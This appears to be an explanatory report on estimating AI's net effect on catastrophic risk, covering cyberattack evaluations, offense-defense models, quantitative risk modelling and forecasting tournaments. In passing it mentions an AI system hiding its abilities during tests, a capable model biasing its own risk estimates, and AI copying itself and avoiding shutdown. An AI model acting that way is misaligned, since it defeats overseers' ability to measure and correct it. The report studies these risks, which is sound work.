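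Disease surveillance has a different difficulty, which is that false alarms can far outnumber real ones. Suppose an AI system screens weekly health reports from 10,000 districts and raises a false alarm on one report in a thousand. That makes ten false alarms a week, or 520 a year. If a dangerous outbreak starts once every five years and the system always catches it, about one alarm in 2,600 is real, and officials may have stopped responding to alarms before it comes. But if cases double every four days, responding twelve days sooner means facing one-eighth as many. A trial would therefore need to measure how much sooner officials act, as well as how often the system is right.

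Diagnosis is easier to test because researchers can compare an AI system's readings with confirmed cases, but those cases are of diseases that doctors already recognise. An engineered pathogen would start with no confirmed cases, so good performance on tuberculosis or influenza is only indirect evidence about how quickly a hospital would notice something new.

Bengio and colleagues cite one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. They leave open whether investing in defensive AI will bring a net security benefit.

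### Attacks on simulated networks

Tests of cyberattack capability have advanced much faster than trials in biology, because researchers can run a simulated network repeatedly. AISI's best-known simulation, "The Last Ones", involves a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

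A month later, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to complete AISI's other simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial control systems, and succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol has since achieved the best result on "The Last Ones", ahead of Claude Mythos 5.

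These tests measure only attack capability. The model starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. AISI notes that its networks lack active defenders and defensive software, and that the model is not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. It concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems by itself, but cannot say whether the model could break into well-defended ones. AISI plans to add active defences, which would make the tests more realistic. The results still would not show how many criminals have access to such a model, or how many companies have security as weak as the simulation's.

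### What defenders have gained

Epoch AI combined roughly fifteen benchmarks to measure cyber capability, but only one, Microsoft's CTI-REALM, deals explicitly with defence. In that test, a model reads reports about threats and writes rules for detecting them. A rise in the average score across the benchmarks is therefore much stronger evidence of improvement in attack than in defence.

Field data give a better view of the defenders' side. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain important software so that they could look for flaws before attackers did. Epoch AI found that the number of flaws rated high or critical at 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. One participant, Palo Alto Networks, claimed that leading models did the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three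 weeks.

Higher spending may explain as much of the increase as the model itself does. Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if companies had spent as much on running them. The maintainers of curl, heavily audited software for transferring data over the internet, had already used several AI tools before they tried Mythos Preview, which found one minor flaw and reported four that were not real. Epoch AI concludes that the model is clearly better than earlier ones at exploiting flaws, but that its advantage in finding them is less certain.

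A count of recorded flaws also does not measure how long each one stayed open. Suppose, using invented figures, that software makers learn of 50 flaws and take 40 days to fix each, for a total exposure of 2,000 flaw-days. AI then doubles the number they learn of to 100. If it also helps them cut the time to fix each flaw to 15 days, exposure falls to 1,500 flaw-days, but if the time falls only to 25 days, exposure rises to 2,500. Exposure would stay the same at 20 days per flaw.

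This example counts every day from discovery to repair as dangerous, although attackers also need time to learn of the flaw and write a program to exploit it. If that takes them 30 days, a company that fixes the flaw in 40 days is exposed for 10. The table includes this delay, again using invented figures, in which AI shortens it to 5 days.

| Invented case | Flaws | Days to fix | Flaw-days | Days to exploit | Flaw-days open to attack |
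|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 50 | 40 | 2,000 | 30 | 500 |
| With AI, faster fixing | 100 | 15 | 1,500 | 5 | 1,000 |
| With AI, slower fixing | 100 | 25 | 2,500 | 5 | 2,000 |

With faster fixing, total exposure has fallen by a quarter, but the part attackers can use has doubled. If the time to exploit had stayed at 30 days, that part would have dropped to zero in both cases with AI. A study of defenders therefore has to measure the time to exploit as well as the time to fix. This matters in practice because Epoch AI found that the clearest improvement was in exploiting flaws. It expects that if models like Mythos became widely available, companies would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks.

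Flaw-days also have limits. They count a flaw in a photo editor the same as one in a power station, and the count starts only when somebody finds the flaw. If AI helps a company repair a flaw that has gone unnoticed for ten years, the repair adds to this year's flaw-days but may prevent a serious attack later.

### How the balance changes with scale

Better tools help both sides find flaws, so the outcome depends partly on how much effort each puts in. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, model this for flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not, which security specialists call zero days. Let *N* be the number of flaws in a system, *A* the attacker's effort and *D* the defender's, with one unit of effort finding one flaw on average. If the two sides search independently, the attacker can expect to hold this many zero days:

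zero days = min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*

The first part is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the second is the share the defender misses. For a system with 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides, the formula gives these results.

| Effort by each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender misses | Zero days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 50 | 50 | 50% | 25 |
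| 90 | 90 | 10% | 9 |
| 100 | 100 | 0% | 0 |

When an attacker and a defender both search a large program for flaws, extra effort by both helps the attacker at first, because while each has found only a few flaws, they will rarely have found the same ones. Further effort helps the defender, who eventually finds nearly all the flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where armies leave gaps in a long front until they are large enough to fill it.

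They give four conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern. A fully defended point must be nearly impossible to attack, and the defender must be able to defend every point fully if it spends enough. If it spends less, the attacker must be able to find gaps. The attack as a whole must fail if it fails at every point, and achieve something if it succeeds at even one. Missile defence probably cannot defend every point fully, because interceptors sometimes miss and get in each other's way. If the attacker doubles its missiles and the defender doubles its interceptors, about twice as many missiles get through.

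Software seems to fit the conditions fairly well, and AI could help defenders in another way. If automated tools tend to find the same flaws, attackers will know of fewer flaws that defenders have missed. According to Epoch AI, the security company AISLE claims that even some small, freely available models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities. The evidence from curl may also mean that the program has few flaws left, although current tools could be unable to find those that remain. The jump in recorded flaws at the 21 organisations suggests that much other software still has many left to find.

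The model leaves out new flaws, but programmers keep adding code, and if AI helps them write it faster, *N* may grow as fast as defenders can search. The model also counts a flaw as harmless once the defender knows about it, although the invented flaw-days show how much can happen before the repair. Garfinkel and Dafoe say that in the long run defenders benefit decisively if they can find most flaws faster than new ones appear.

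*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which is about organisations that lag behind in security, objects that the favourable result depends on companies investing in defence. In the formula, if *D* stays at zero, the attacker keeps every flaw it finds and the balance never shifts towards the defender. A hospital that cannot afford to update its computers may stay in that position, while a large bank with its own security team benefits from the same advance in AI.

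Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work, but we can apply their conditions to biology. Defending every point would be difficult. A program has a limited number of flaws, but the number of possible pathogens is vast, and an attacker can choose one that existing vaccines do not stop. If defenders have to prepare for pathogens one at a time, biodefence is more like missile defence than software security. Protective masks and cleaner indoor air work against many pathogens at once, so they make full coverage more plausible. AI could help engineers design masks and air-cleaning equipment, but people would still have to make, buy and use them.

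Early access to better models could compensate for an unfavourable balance. In July 2026 AISI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI cautions that this does not predict whether open models will match more recent advances as quickly. Four months is long enough to repair many software flaws, but too short to develop a vaccine and distribute it worldwide. A better model may also not be enough in biology. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that a very capable protein-prediction system may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone developed with a weaker one.

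Researchers also disagree about whether it is worth asking which side AI favours. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls the overall balance unclear and often contentious. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that the term can refer to the incentive to attack, the extent of the damage or the difficulty of an attack, among other things. It argues that knowing which side has the advantage may not be very useful, because the goal is to shift the balance towards defence either way. That is reasonable advice for someone deciding which tools to build, but estimating total risk still requires knowing which side AI favours. The answer can also depend on which meaning is used, since AI could make attacks more common but less damaging.

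### Natural pandemics, nuclear mistakes and asteroids

People also hope that AI will reduce hazards that neither AI nor criminals cause. Natural pandemics are the most promising of these to measure, because small outbreaks happen every year. Health agencies could introduce an AI warning system in randomly chosen regions first, then compare how long regions with and without it take to respond to outbreaks. The results would be weaker evidence about a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity, because such a disease might overwhelm hospitals even with an early warning.

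AI might also help military officers recognise a false warning of nuclear attack, or it might speed up decisions so much that nobody has time to check. Researchers could test part of this in exercises by counting how often officers with and without AI believe a false warning or dismiss a real one. An exercise cannot reproduce the fear and confusion of a real crisis, or show how often such crises would occur.

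A small improvement here could still matter a lot. If the yearly chance of nuclear war were 1%, the rate Hellman gives for the failure of deterrence, cutting it by a tenth would lower the chance of at least one war in a century from 63% to 60%. Raising it by a tenth would increase the chance to 67%.

Asteroids are at the other extreme. AI could help astronomers search telescope images, and they could count the additional asteroids it finds. But finding an asteroid reduces the risk only if someone can deflect it or move people out of its way. Hellman gives the chance of an impact that causes extinction as one in 100 million a year. At that rate, removing the danger would lower the risk over a century by about a ten-thousandth of a percentage point. As with other natural disasters, the possible benefit is larger if a catastrophe is defined as the death of a tenth of humanity.

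## Risk models that turn a capability into expected harm

A test can show that an AI system breaks into simulated networks, but not how much damage criminals would do with it. To estimate that, researchers build a risk model, an explicit chain of steps from a hazard to a harm with a probability or quantity attached to each step. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) divide this work into building scenarios and estimating how likely and how harmful they are. They found that most work on AI treats the two separately. Some researchers describe detailed scenarios without probabilities, while others measure whatever is easy to measure.

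### Trees and networks

The main techniques come from nuclear and aerospace engineering. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first to use them on a large scale. A fault tree starts from an unwanted event and works backwards to its causes. For example, the event at the top of the tree might be a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. To succeed, the criminals must get into the network, reach the important machines, and lock the files before anyone stops them, so these three steps appear below the attack, joined by AND. The criminals can get in if an employee falls for a fraudulent email or if they exploit a software flaw, so these two causes appear below the first step, joined by OR.

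Analysts calculate from the bottom up. To use invented figures, suppose the email works 37.5% of the time and the flaw works 20% of the time. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.625 × 0.8, or 50%. At an AND, where every step must succeed, analysts multiply the probabilities. With a 40% chance of reaching the important machines and a 50% chance of locking the files, the whole attack succeeds 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 10% of the time.

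An event tree works forwards from a starting event to everything that could follow. In the same example, criminals fail to get in on half of their attempts, get in but go no further on 30%, reach the important machines but fail to lock the files on 10%, and succeed on 10%. The tree shows partial successes, which is useful if criminals who cannot lock the files can still steal them.

Both kinds of tree become awkward when several steps share a cause. A Bayesian network can represent the shared cause directly. It is a diagram with arrows from each factor to the factors it influences, and each factor has a table giving its probability for every combination of its direct causes. Suppose half of the attackers are skilled and succeed at the three steps 80%, 70% and 80% of the time, while the other half succeed 20%, 10% and 20% of the time. The average success rates are still 50%, 40% and 50%, which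 multiply to 10%. But skilled attackers complete 44.8% of their attacks and unskilled ones 0.4%, so 22.6% of all attempts succeed.

Analysts can also update a Bayesian network as evidence arrives. In this example, an attacker who has broken into the computer network is 80% likely to be skilled, so the chance that they reach the important machines rises from 40% to 58%.

### Multiplying through to damage

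To calculate expected damage from the chance of success, analysts also need the number of attackers, how often each one tries, and what a successful attack costs. In the simple case with a 10% chance of success, suppose ten criminal groups each make two attempts a year and each success costs $50 million. Suppose AI then lets each group make three attempts a year and raises the chances at the three steps to 60%, 50% and 60%.

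| Invented example | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Attempts per group per year | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Chance of success | 10% | 18% | 1.8 |
| Damage per success | $50 million | $50 million | 1 |
| Expected damage per year | $100 million | $270 million | 2.7 |

No step became more than 25% more likely, but expected damage nearly tripled because the gains multiply. An error in any input is multiplied into the result in the same way.

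### Where the numbers come from

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe a six-step method for filling in such a table with evidence. The first step is to choose scenarios. For cyberattacks, they combine types of attacker, target and attack to get 560 possible scenarios. They then keep a small number that are plausible, mostly common in the historical record, and likely to show the different ways AI helps attackers.

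Next, they split each scenario into the four factors in the table and break the chance of success into smaller steps. For cyberattacks they use MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 goals attackers pursue, such as getting into a network or moving between its machines. Smaller steps are easier to estimate and show where an attack is most likely to fail. But too much detail can make the result worse. Analysts may leave out routes an attacker would find, and experts may each picture a different attack, so that their combined answers don't describe any attack that could happen.

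The third step is to estimate the baseline, the damage to expect if attackers get no significant help from AI. Analysts use crime statistics, incident reports and case studies, and ask a specialist to review the estimate. To test whether a reviewer would notice mistakes, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but they tested only one reviewer, and deliberate errors may be easier to spot than honest ones.

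Fourth, they choose benchmarks as indicators of what an AI system can do, because benchmarks are cheap to run on every new system, whereas the results of an uplift trial soon go out of date. The benchmark must be hard enough that the best systems still fail many tasks, and the researchers rank its tasks by difficulty.

In the fifth step, experts connect the benchmark to the risk model. Roughly speaking, they estimate how likely a criminal group with full access to an AI system is to succeed at a given part of the attack if a certain task is the hardest that the system can solve. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those values. The experts then discuss their reasons and answer again. One ransomware model has ten factors and five benchmark tasks for each, so every expert has to give 50 such answers.

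Finally, the researchers turn these answers into probability distributions. For quantities such as damage, they use a curve whose average depends on its lowest value *a*, its most likely value *m* and its highest value *b*:

average = (*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6

If a successful attack most likely costs $35 million but could cost from $20 million to $140 million, the average is $50 million. A Monte Carlo simulation draws one value for each factor, calculates the damage, and repeats this many times. This gives an average yearly damage and a range around it.

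This range reflects the experts' uncertainty about the inputs and leaves out chance variation from year to year. Even if the experts agreed on every number in the invented example, with an average of 5.4 successful attacks a year with AI, some years would have two and others nine. Simulation also adds no evidence, so if the experts all misunderstand what a benchmark score means for real attacks, running the simulation a million times will not reveal the mistake.

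### Nine models of cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) used this method to build nine risk models. They cover attacks ranging from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to state hackers stealing secrets, including ransomware attacks on small and large companies and sabotage of power, water and other infrastructure. The two benchmarks were Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software vulnerabilities.

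The researchers compared the baseline with two levels of AI. One was the best available in October 2025, when leading systems completed 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. The other was a hypothetical system that could complete both benchmarks. The 2025 level predates Claude Mythos Preview and the other systems that have since completed AISI's simulated attacks, so it no longer describes the best AI that an attacker might use.

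With 2025 AI, expected damage was above the baseline in seven of the nine models, with the largest proportional increase for fraudulent emails from amateurs. The hypothetical system generally raised damage further. All four factors contributed, but none was the main cause in every model, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The study calculates each factor's share of the increase from the logarithm of its ratio. In the invented example, this method would attribute 41% of the increase to extra attempts and 59% to the better chance of success.

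Murray and colleagues picked only scenarios in which they expected AI to help attackers noticeably, so finding increased risk in seven of the nine is weak evidence about whether AI raises cyber risk as a whole. The models do add detail about how AI might help attackers. For example, in the models more attackers target small companies, but the number targeting large ones changes little.

Expected damage fell in the models of state espionage and of ransomware against large companies. One explanation is that 2025 AI tools could slow down or mislead skilled attackers. The drop could also be an artifact of the method, because the estimates with AI often had a narrower and more symmetrical range than the baseline. Such a range lowers the average even when the best guess stays the same, so the shape of a range can determine whether AI appears to raise or lower risk. In the damage formula, for example,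 narrowing the range from $20–140 million to $20–50 million cuts the average from $50 million to $35 million, while the most likely value stays at $35 million.

### Human and simulated experts

Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine models, the one on ransomware against small companies. Nine of the 43 invited specialists took part. For the other eight models, the researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different cybersecurity experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

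Both the human and the simulated experts estimated the ransomware model, so their answers can be compared. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, differed much more and were often lower, by up to 70%. If three quantities are each 70% too low, their product is about 37 times too small. In the study, the human estimate of the total increase in risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated one.

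The humans were not necessarily right. One gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently having ignored it, and another gave the same answer for all five levels of AI capability. Some gave narrow ranges even though their views were far from the rest of the group's. The simulated experts sometimes predicted less damage from a more capable AI system. They also agreed with one another more than the humans did, perhaps only because one AI system played all five roles and their opinions were not independent.

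In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, the report of a workshop with 22 specialists, Jackson and colleagues add that the method becomes circular when AI systems estimate the risks of AI systems. A more capable system might recognise the task and bias its answers. Murray and colleagues describe their results as illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

### When errors move together

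The method's uncertainty also depends on whether errors in different steps are related. Suppose experts think each of the three chances with AI in the invented example is equally likely to be 20 percentage points too high or too low. If the errors are independent, they tend to partly cancel out. But if the benchmark understates what AI can do, all three chances are probably too low.

| Invented example with AI | Independent errors | Errors that move together |
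|---|---|---|
| Average yearly damage | $270 million | $372 million |
| Standard deviation | $177 million | $300 million |
| Chance that damage is above $500 million | 12.5% | 50% |

The average rises because the three chances are multiplied together, so high values raise the result more than low values lower it. When all three are high, the attack succeeds 44.8% of the time, 26.8 points above the original 18%. When all three are low, it succeeds 4.8% of the time, 13.2 points below the original.

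Correlation can also change the estimated effect of AI. History gives some guidance about the baseline, so suppose the baseline probabilities are uncertain by only 10 percentage points either way. If those errors are also correlated, expected baseline damage rises from $100 million to $114 million. The expected damage that AI adds then rises from $170 million to $258 million, even though the best guesses stay the same.

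More criminals may also attack if their chance of success is high. Suppose there are fifteen groups when all three chances are high and five when all three are low. The average is still ten groups, but average damage rises to $522 million.

Murray and colleagues deal with part of this problem. In each simulation run, they take all the values from a single expert, so that one person's high estimates stay together. They also ask experts for the chance of each step given that the previous one succeeded. But they do not model the link between the number of attackers and the chance of success.

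Estimating every correlation in a risk model would take a lot of work. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model with ten factors has 45 pairs that could be correlated. Most current models assume independence, which the workshop paper says is rarely justified, because an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it evade detection. One shared cause, an AI system hiding its abilities during tests, could matter more than all the others because it would make every estimate based on the system's benchmark scores too low at the same time.

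### Alternatives to following one attack

Other researchers have built risk models for different purposes. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) try to determine when an AI system's risk becomes intolerable. They reviewed the thresholds that AI companies have published and found that most describe a capability, such as automating attacks on well-defended targets. Few contain numbers, though the company Magic would treat a tenfold cut in the cost of finding unknown software flaws as critical.

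They propose using a Bayesian network to estimate the risk itself, with fraudulent emails as their case study. The network represents the wider system rather than one attack from start to finish, and it can include defences such as email filters, so it is better suited to studying how AI both raises and lowers risk. A threshold could then be set on the probability of harm above a certain size. Dependence between factors still matters. In the invented example, a rule that allowed at most a 20% chance of damage above $500 million would permit the AI system if the errors were independent and forbid it if they rose and fell together.

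Bayesian networks quickly become hard to fill in as the number of causes grows. If a factor has three direct causes, each either present or absent, experts must give a probability for each of eight combinations. With ten causes, there are 1,024 combinations. A standard Bayesian network also cannot contain loops, so it cannot directly represent attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other.

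Wisakanto and colleagues, whose 2025 framework the workshop paper summarises, adapted probabilistic risk assessment from engineering to AI. They try to avoid the choice of a few familiar attacks by searching systematically for hazards. Assessors go through an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge, what it has access to, and the parts of society it could affect. They trace paths forwards from the system to possible harms and backwards from the harms to the system. The probability of a harmful scenario is then

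P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

With invented values of 90%, 5% and 2%, the result is 0.09%. The framework places probabilities and harms in broad bands that span orders of magnitude, which avoids implying more precision than weak evidence supports. However, broad bands measure change poorly and would either hide or exaggerate a small net effect. A risk that quadrupled from 0.2% to 0.8% would stay within a band running from 0.1% to 1%, while a rise from 0.09% to 0.11% would move a risk into that band from the one below.

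### Pricing events that have never happened

Another difficulty is that nobody can assign a probability to an event nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) starts from this problem and divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. An analyst who relies only on past events treats the last two groups as impossible.

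Their model for reducing this gap is terrorism insurance. The US Terrorism Risk Insurance Act requires insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks. In one scenario, a car bomb explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday and spreads radioactive caesium up to about ten kilometres downwind. Insurers estimate the property damage, the cost of interrupted business and the medical bills of workers in the area.

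Carpenter and colleagues propose doing the same for AI, repeatedly. One team would write detailed scenarios, and a separate group of underwriters would estimate each one's probability and cost. An agency would combine the estimates, publish them and commission another scenario. In one example, a terrorist uses an AI system to find a nerve agent that is cheap to make, then leaves traces in twenty subway cars that carry 5,000 people. Keeping the two groups apart makes sense because people who spend weeks on a vivid story may come to believe it. Detail can also restrain pessimism, since a long list of specific events is less likely to happen in full than a loosely defined disaster is to happen in some form.

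The same detail makes total risk hard to estimate. A bomb at a particular corner on a particular Tuesday has almost no chance of happening, so analysts must decide how many similar attacks that scenario represents. If they choose a thousand instead of a hundred, the estimated risk is ten times as high.

The insurance approach separates how often events happen from how large the losses are, which is important for catastrophic risk. The invented ransomware example with AI has expected damage of $270 million a year. So does an event that happens once every 200 years and costs $54 billion. Comparing only expected damage treats the two as equal, although only the second could be part of a global catastrophe.

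Risks with the same frequency and average loss can have very different chances of an extreme loss. In the ransomware example, an average of 5.4 attacks succeed each year, at an average cost of $50 million each. If losses follow an exponential distribution, the simplest case that Carpenter and colleagues mention, an attack that costs more than $1 billion happens about once in 90 million years. If they follow a power law with an exponent of 1.5 and the same average, one happens about every 86 years. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method, which asks experts about average damage, probably underestimates risk when rare, enormous losses are possible. They recommend modelling such losses separately.

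### What the models leave out

None of these approaches yet estimates the net effect of AI on total catastrophic risk. Murray and colleagues found that scenarios had to be very specific before experts could estimate them, which made it impractical to cover every scenario. Nine models cannot represent all cybercrime, and their estimates are difficult to add up because the models can overlap. If one gang steals passwords and another uses them in a ransomware attack, the same damage could appear in two models. Entirely new kinds of attack are missing because they have no history from which to set a baseline.

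Biological attacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control would need their own models. Murray and colleagues believe their method can be adapted to all three, but have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. Loss of control has no AI-free baseline for comparison, because the AI system itself is the source of the danger.

Most of the models also assume that defences stay the same. The cyber study justifies this by arguing that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders, but even a slow response from defenders could change the result. If companies in the invented example used AI to spot intruders sooner, and this cut the chance that attackers lock the files from 60% to 22%, expected damage would fall back to about $100 million, even though attackers kept all their other gains. BountyBench could help to model the defenders' response because it also tests whether an AI system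 can repair flaws, but the study uses its scores only to estimate the gains to attackers. The study also assumes that attackers have unrestricted access to AI. If safeguards kept half of the ten groups from using it, expected damage would be $185 million instead of $270 million.

Feedback would also change the figures, because heavy losses may persuade companies to spend more on security and successful attacks may attract more criminals. Researchers can represent this by building a copy of the network for each year, with arrows from one year's losses to the next year's defences. That multiplies the number of estimates they need, and experts already struggle with 50. Researchers could instead keep the model simple and update it often, but workshop participants doubted that the field has the resources to update it often enough.

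They recommended using several models with different assumptions, as climate scientists and epidemiologists do. If the results agree, confidence should increase, and if they differ, comparing the models shows which assumptions matter most. But agreement is reassuring only about the assumptions that vary between models, so models that all leave out defenders could agree closely and all be wrong.

Jackson and colleagues suggest that many current methods may in effect give lower bounds on risk because they leave out some scenarios. Omitting whole categories of harm does tend to make the total too low. However, assuming fixed defenders and unrestricted access raises the estimate for each scenario, and nobody knows whether this outweighs the omissions.

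Like incident counts, these models leave out the harm that AI prevents. Suppose AI adds at least $170 million a year in damage from ransomware. If the harm it prevents elsewhere is worth at most $100 million a year, the net effect is harmful. If the harm prevented could be worth $500 million, we can't tell from the lower bound whether AI increases or reduces harm overall.

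## Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments

Risk models cannot yet cover every route from AI to catastrophe, so researchers also ask people to estimate the probability directly. Respondents can consider routes that no model includes, such as an AI system escaping human control, but nobody else can check how they weighed the evidence. Estimates for the worst outcomes range from about 0.1% to 50%, partly because people disagree about AI and partly because researchers differ in how they word the question, find respondents and average the answers.

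### Ways of asking

Beard and colleagues rate methods of estimating existential risk on four criteria. Rigour is how well a method uses the little evidence there is, and uncertainty is how well it deals with doubt. Accessibility is how easily a small research group can apply the method, and utility is how much the results help people make decisions. These are their informal ratings for the methods that rely on judgement.

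| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Simple survey | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Survey that gives some people more weight | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured elicitation, such as Delphi | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction market | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

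In a simple survey, each expert answers once and researchers take the middle answer or the average. This can work well if the experts judge independently and each is a little more likely to be right than wrong, because their errors then tend to cancel out. But experts read the same papers and meet at the same conferences. If they share a mistake, asking more of them makes the result seem more reliable without making it more accurate.

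Researchers can instead give more weight to the experts who do best on questions with known answers, as Roger Cooke's method does. But there is no set of past AI catastrophes to base such questions on, and Beard and colleagues see no obvious way to tell whether skill at short-term AI forecasts carries over to long-term ones.

A good interviewer can also get better answers. Beard and colleagues describe how David Manheim asked infectious-disease experts about a natural disease that kills a billion people. When they doubted that it could ever happen, he asked what fundamental reason ruled it out, and then what properties such a disease would need. Most then gave useful answers and roughly agreed. One still called the event impossible, but now gave the reason that public health agencies would always stop it.

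In a Delphi panel, a facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and the reasons for them between rounds. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and an expert who misread the question can correct the mistake. However, some people move towards the group only to avoid standing out, and in the results this looks the same as being persuaded.

### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can check

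In a forecasting tournament, people compete to make accurate forecasts, and in some tournaments they also discuss their reasons in teams. Organisers often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a 70% forecast scores 0.3², or 0.09, and a 40% forecast scores 0.36. The Good Judgment Project used such scores to pick out superforecasters from more than 2,000 participants. The superforecasters were considerably less successful when forecasting more than a year ahead.

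A tournament cannot use this score for a catastrophe that may happen by 2100, because the organisers would have to wait decades to award the prizes. If the catastrophe were human extinction, they could never award them. Metaculus, a forecasting site, therefore asks people to answer its question on extinction in good faith.

Reciprocal scoring is a substitute for scoring forecasts against outcomes. Two groups work separately on the same question, and organisers reward each forecaster for predicting the other group's median answer. Suppose you think the chance of a catastrophe is 4%. If you expect the other group to study the same evidence carefully, 4% is also your best guess at their answer, so you gain by working hard and reporting what you believe. But the method also rewards knowing the other group's biases. If you know that most of them belong to a movement whose members usually say 10%,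 your best answer is 10%, whatever you think of the evidence.

There is some evidence that people with good reciprocal scores also make better short-range forecasts, but it is unknown whether they make better forecasts for 2100.

### The 2022 tournament

Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute used reciprocal scoring in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in fields related to catastrophic risk. They worked through four stages, partly in teams, and could win prizes for well-written explanations of their forecasts.

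The median superforecaster gave a 2.13% chance that AI would cause the death of more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 12%. For human extinction caused by AI, the figures were 0.38% and 3%. The experts' estimates were about six times as high for catastrophe and eight times as high for extinction.

Months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap, although the organisers had given both groups a reason to persuade each other. Some participants later complained that many of their teammates barely took part, and that a few gave contradictory answers, such as a higher probability for an event by 2030 than by 2050. Others thought 59 questions were too many to discuss properly.

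The top fifth of superforecasters by reciprocal score put the risk of extinction from AI at only 0.088%. This could mean that the most skilful forecasters saw the least danger, or that people with views typical of their group found it easier to guess what others would say.

Although the two groups disagreed about the risk, both gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent catastrophes.

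### What divides sceptics from worried experts

The Institute followed up in April and May 2023 with a smaller project, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. The project brought together 11 people who were sceptical of the danger, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 worried experts. Over eight weeks, they read, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31.

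Both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics' arguments explain only part of that fall. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had started to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

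Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap. The sceptics also expected powerful AI. They gave a median probability of 90% that AI would surpass humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, compared with 88% for the worried group.

The participants then looked for cruxes, questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Sceptics would worry more after such a finding, and the concerned participants would worry less if years passed without one. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would shrink the gap between the estimates of a typical pair, one from each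 side, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

A reduction this small makes sense given the chance of each answer. A participant might put the risk at 25%, and expect to change this to 6.2% if a question turned out one way and 29.7% if it turned out the other. The first answer would lower their estimate substantially, but they think it has only a 20% chance. The other answer has an 80% chance and would raise their estimate by less than five points. By the project's measure, a question like this is among the more informative ones that participants found.

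Most of the disagreement was about the longer term. The worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. When the researchers asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a 50% fall in population or very low well-being, the median probability was 40% in the worried group and 30% among the sceptics. The two groups also had different starting points. The sceptics began with how slowly the world usually changes, and the worried group with what happened to less intelligent species after humans arrived.

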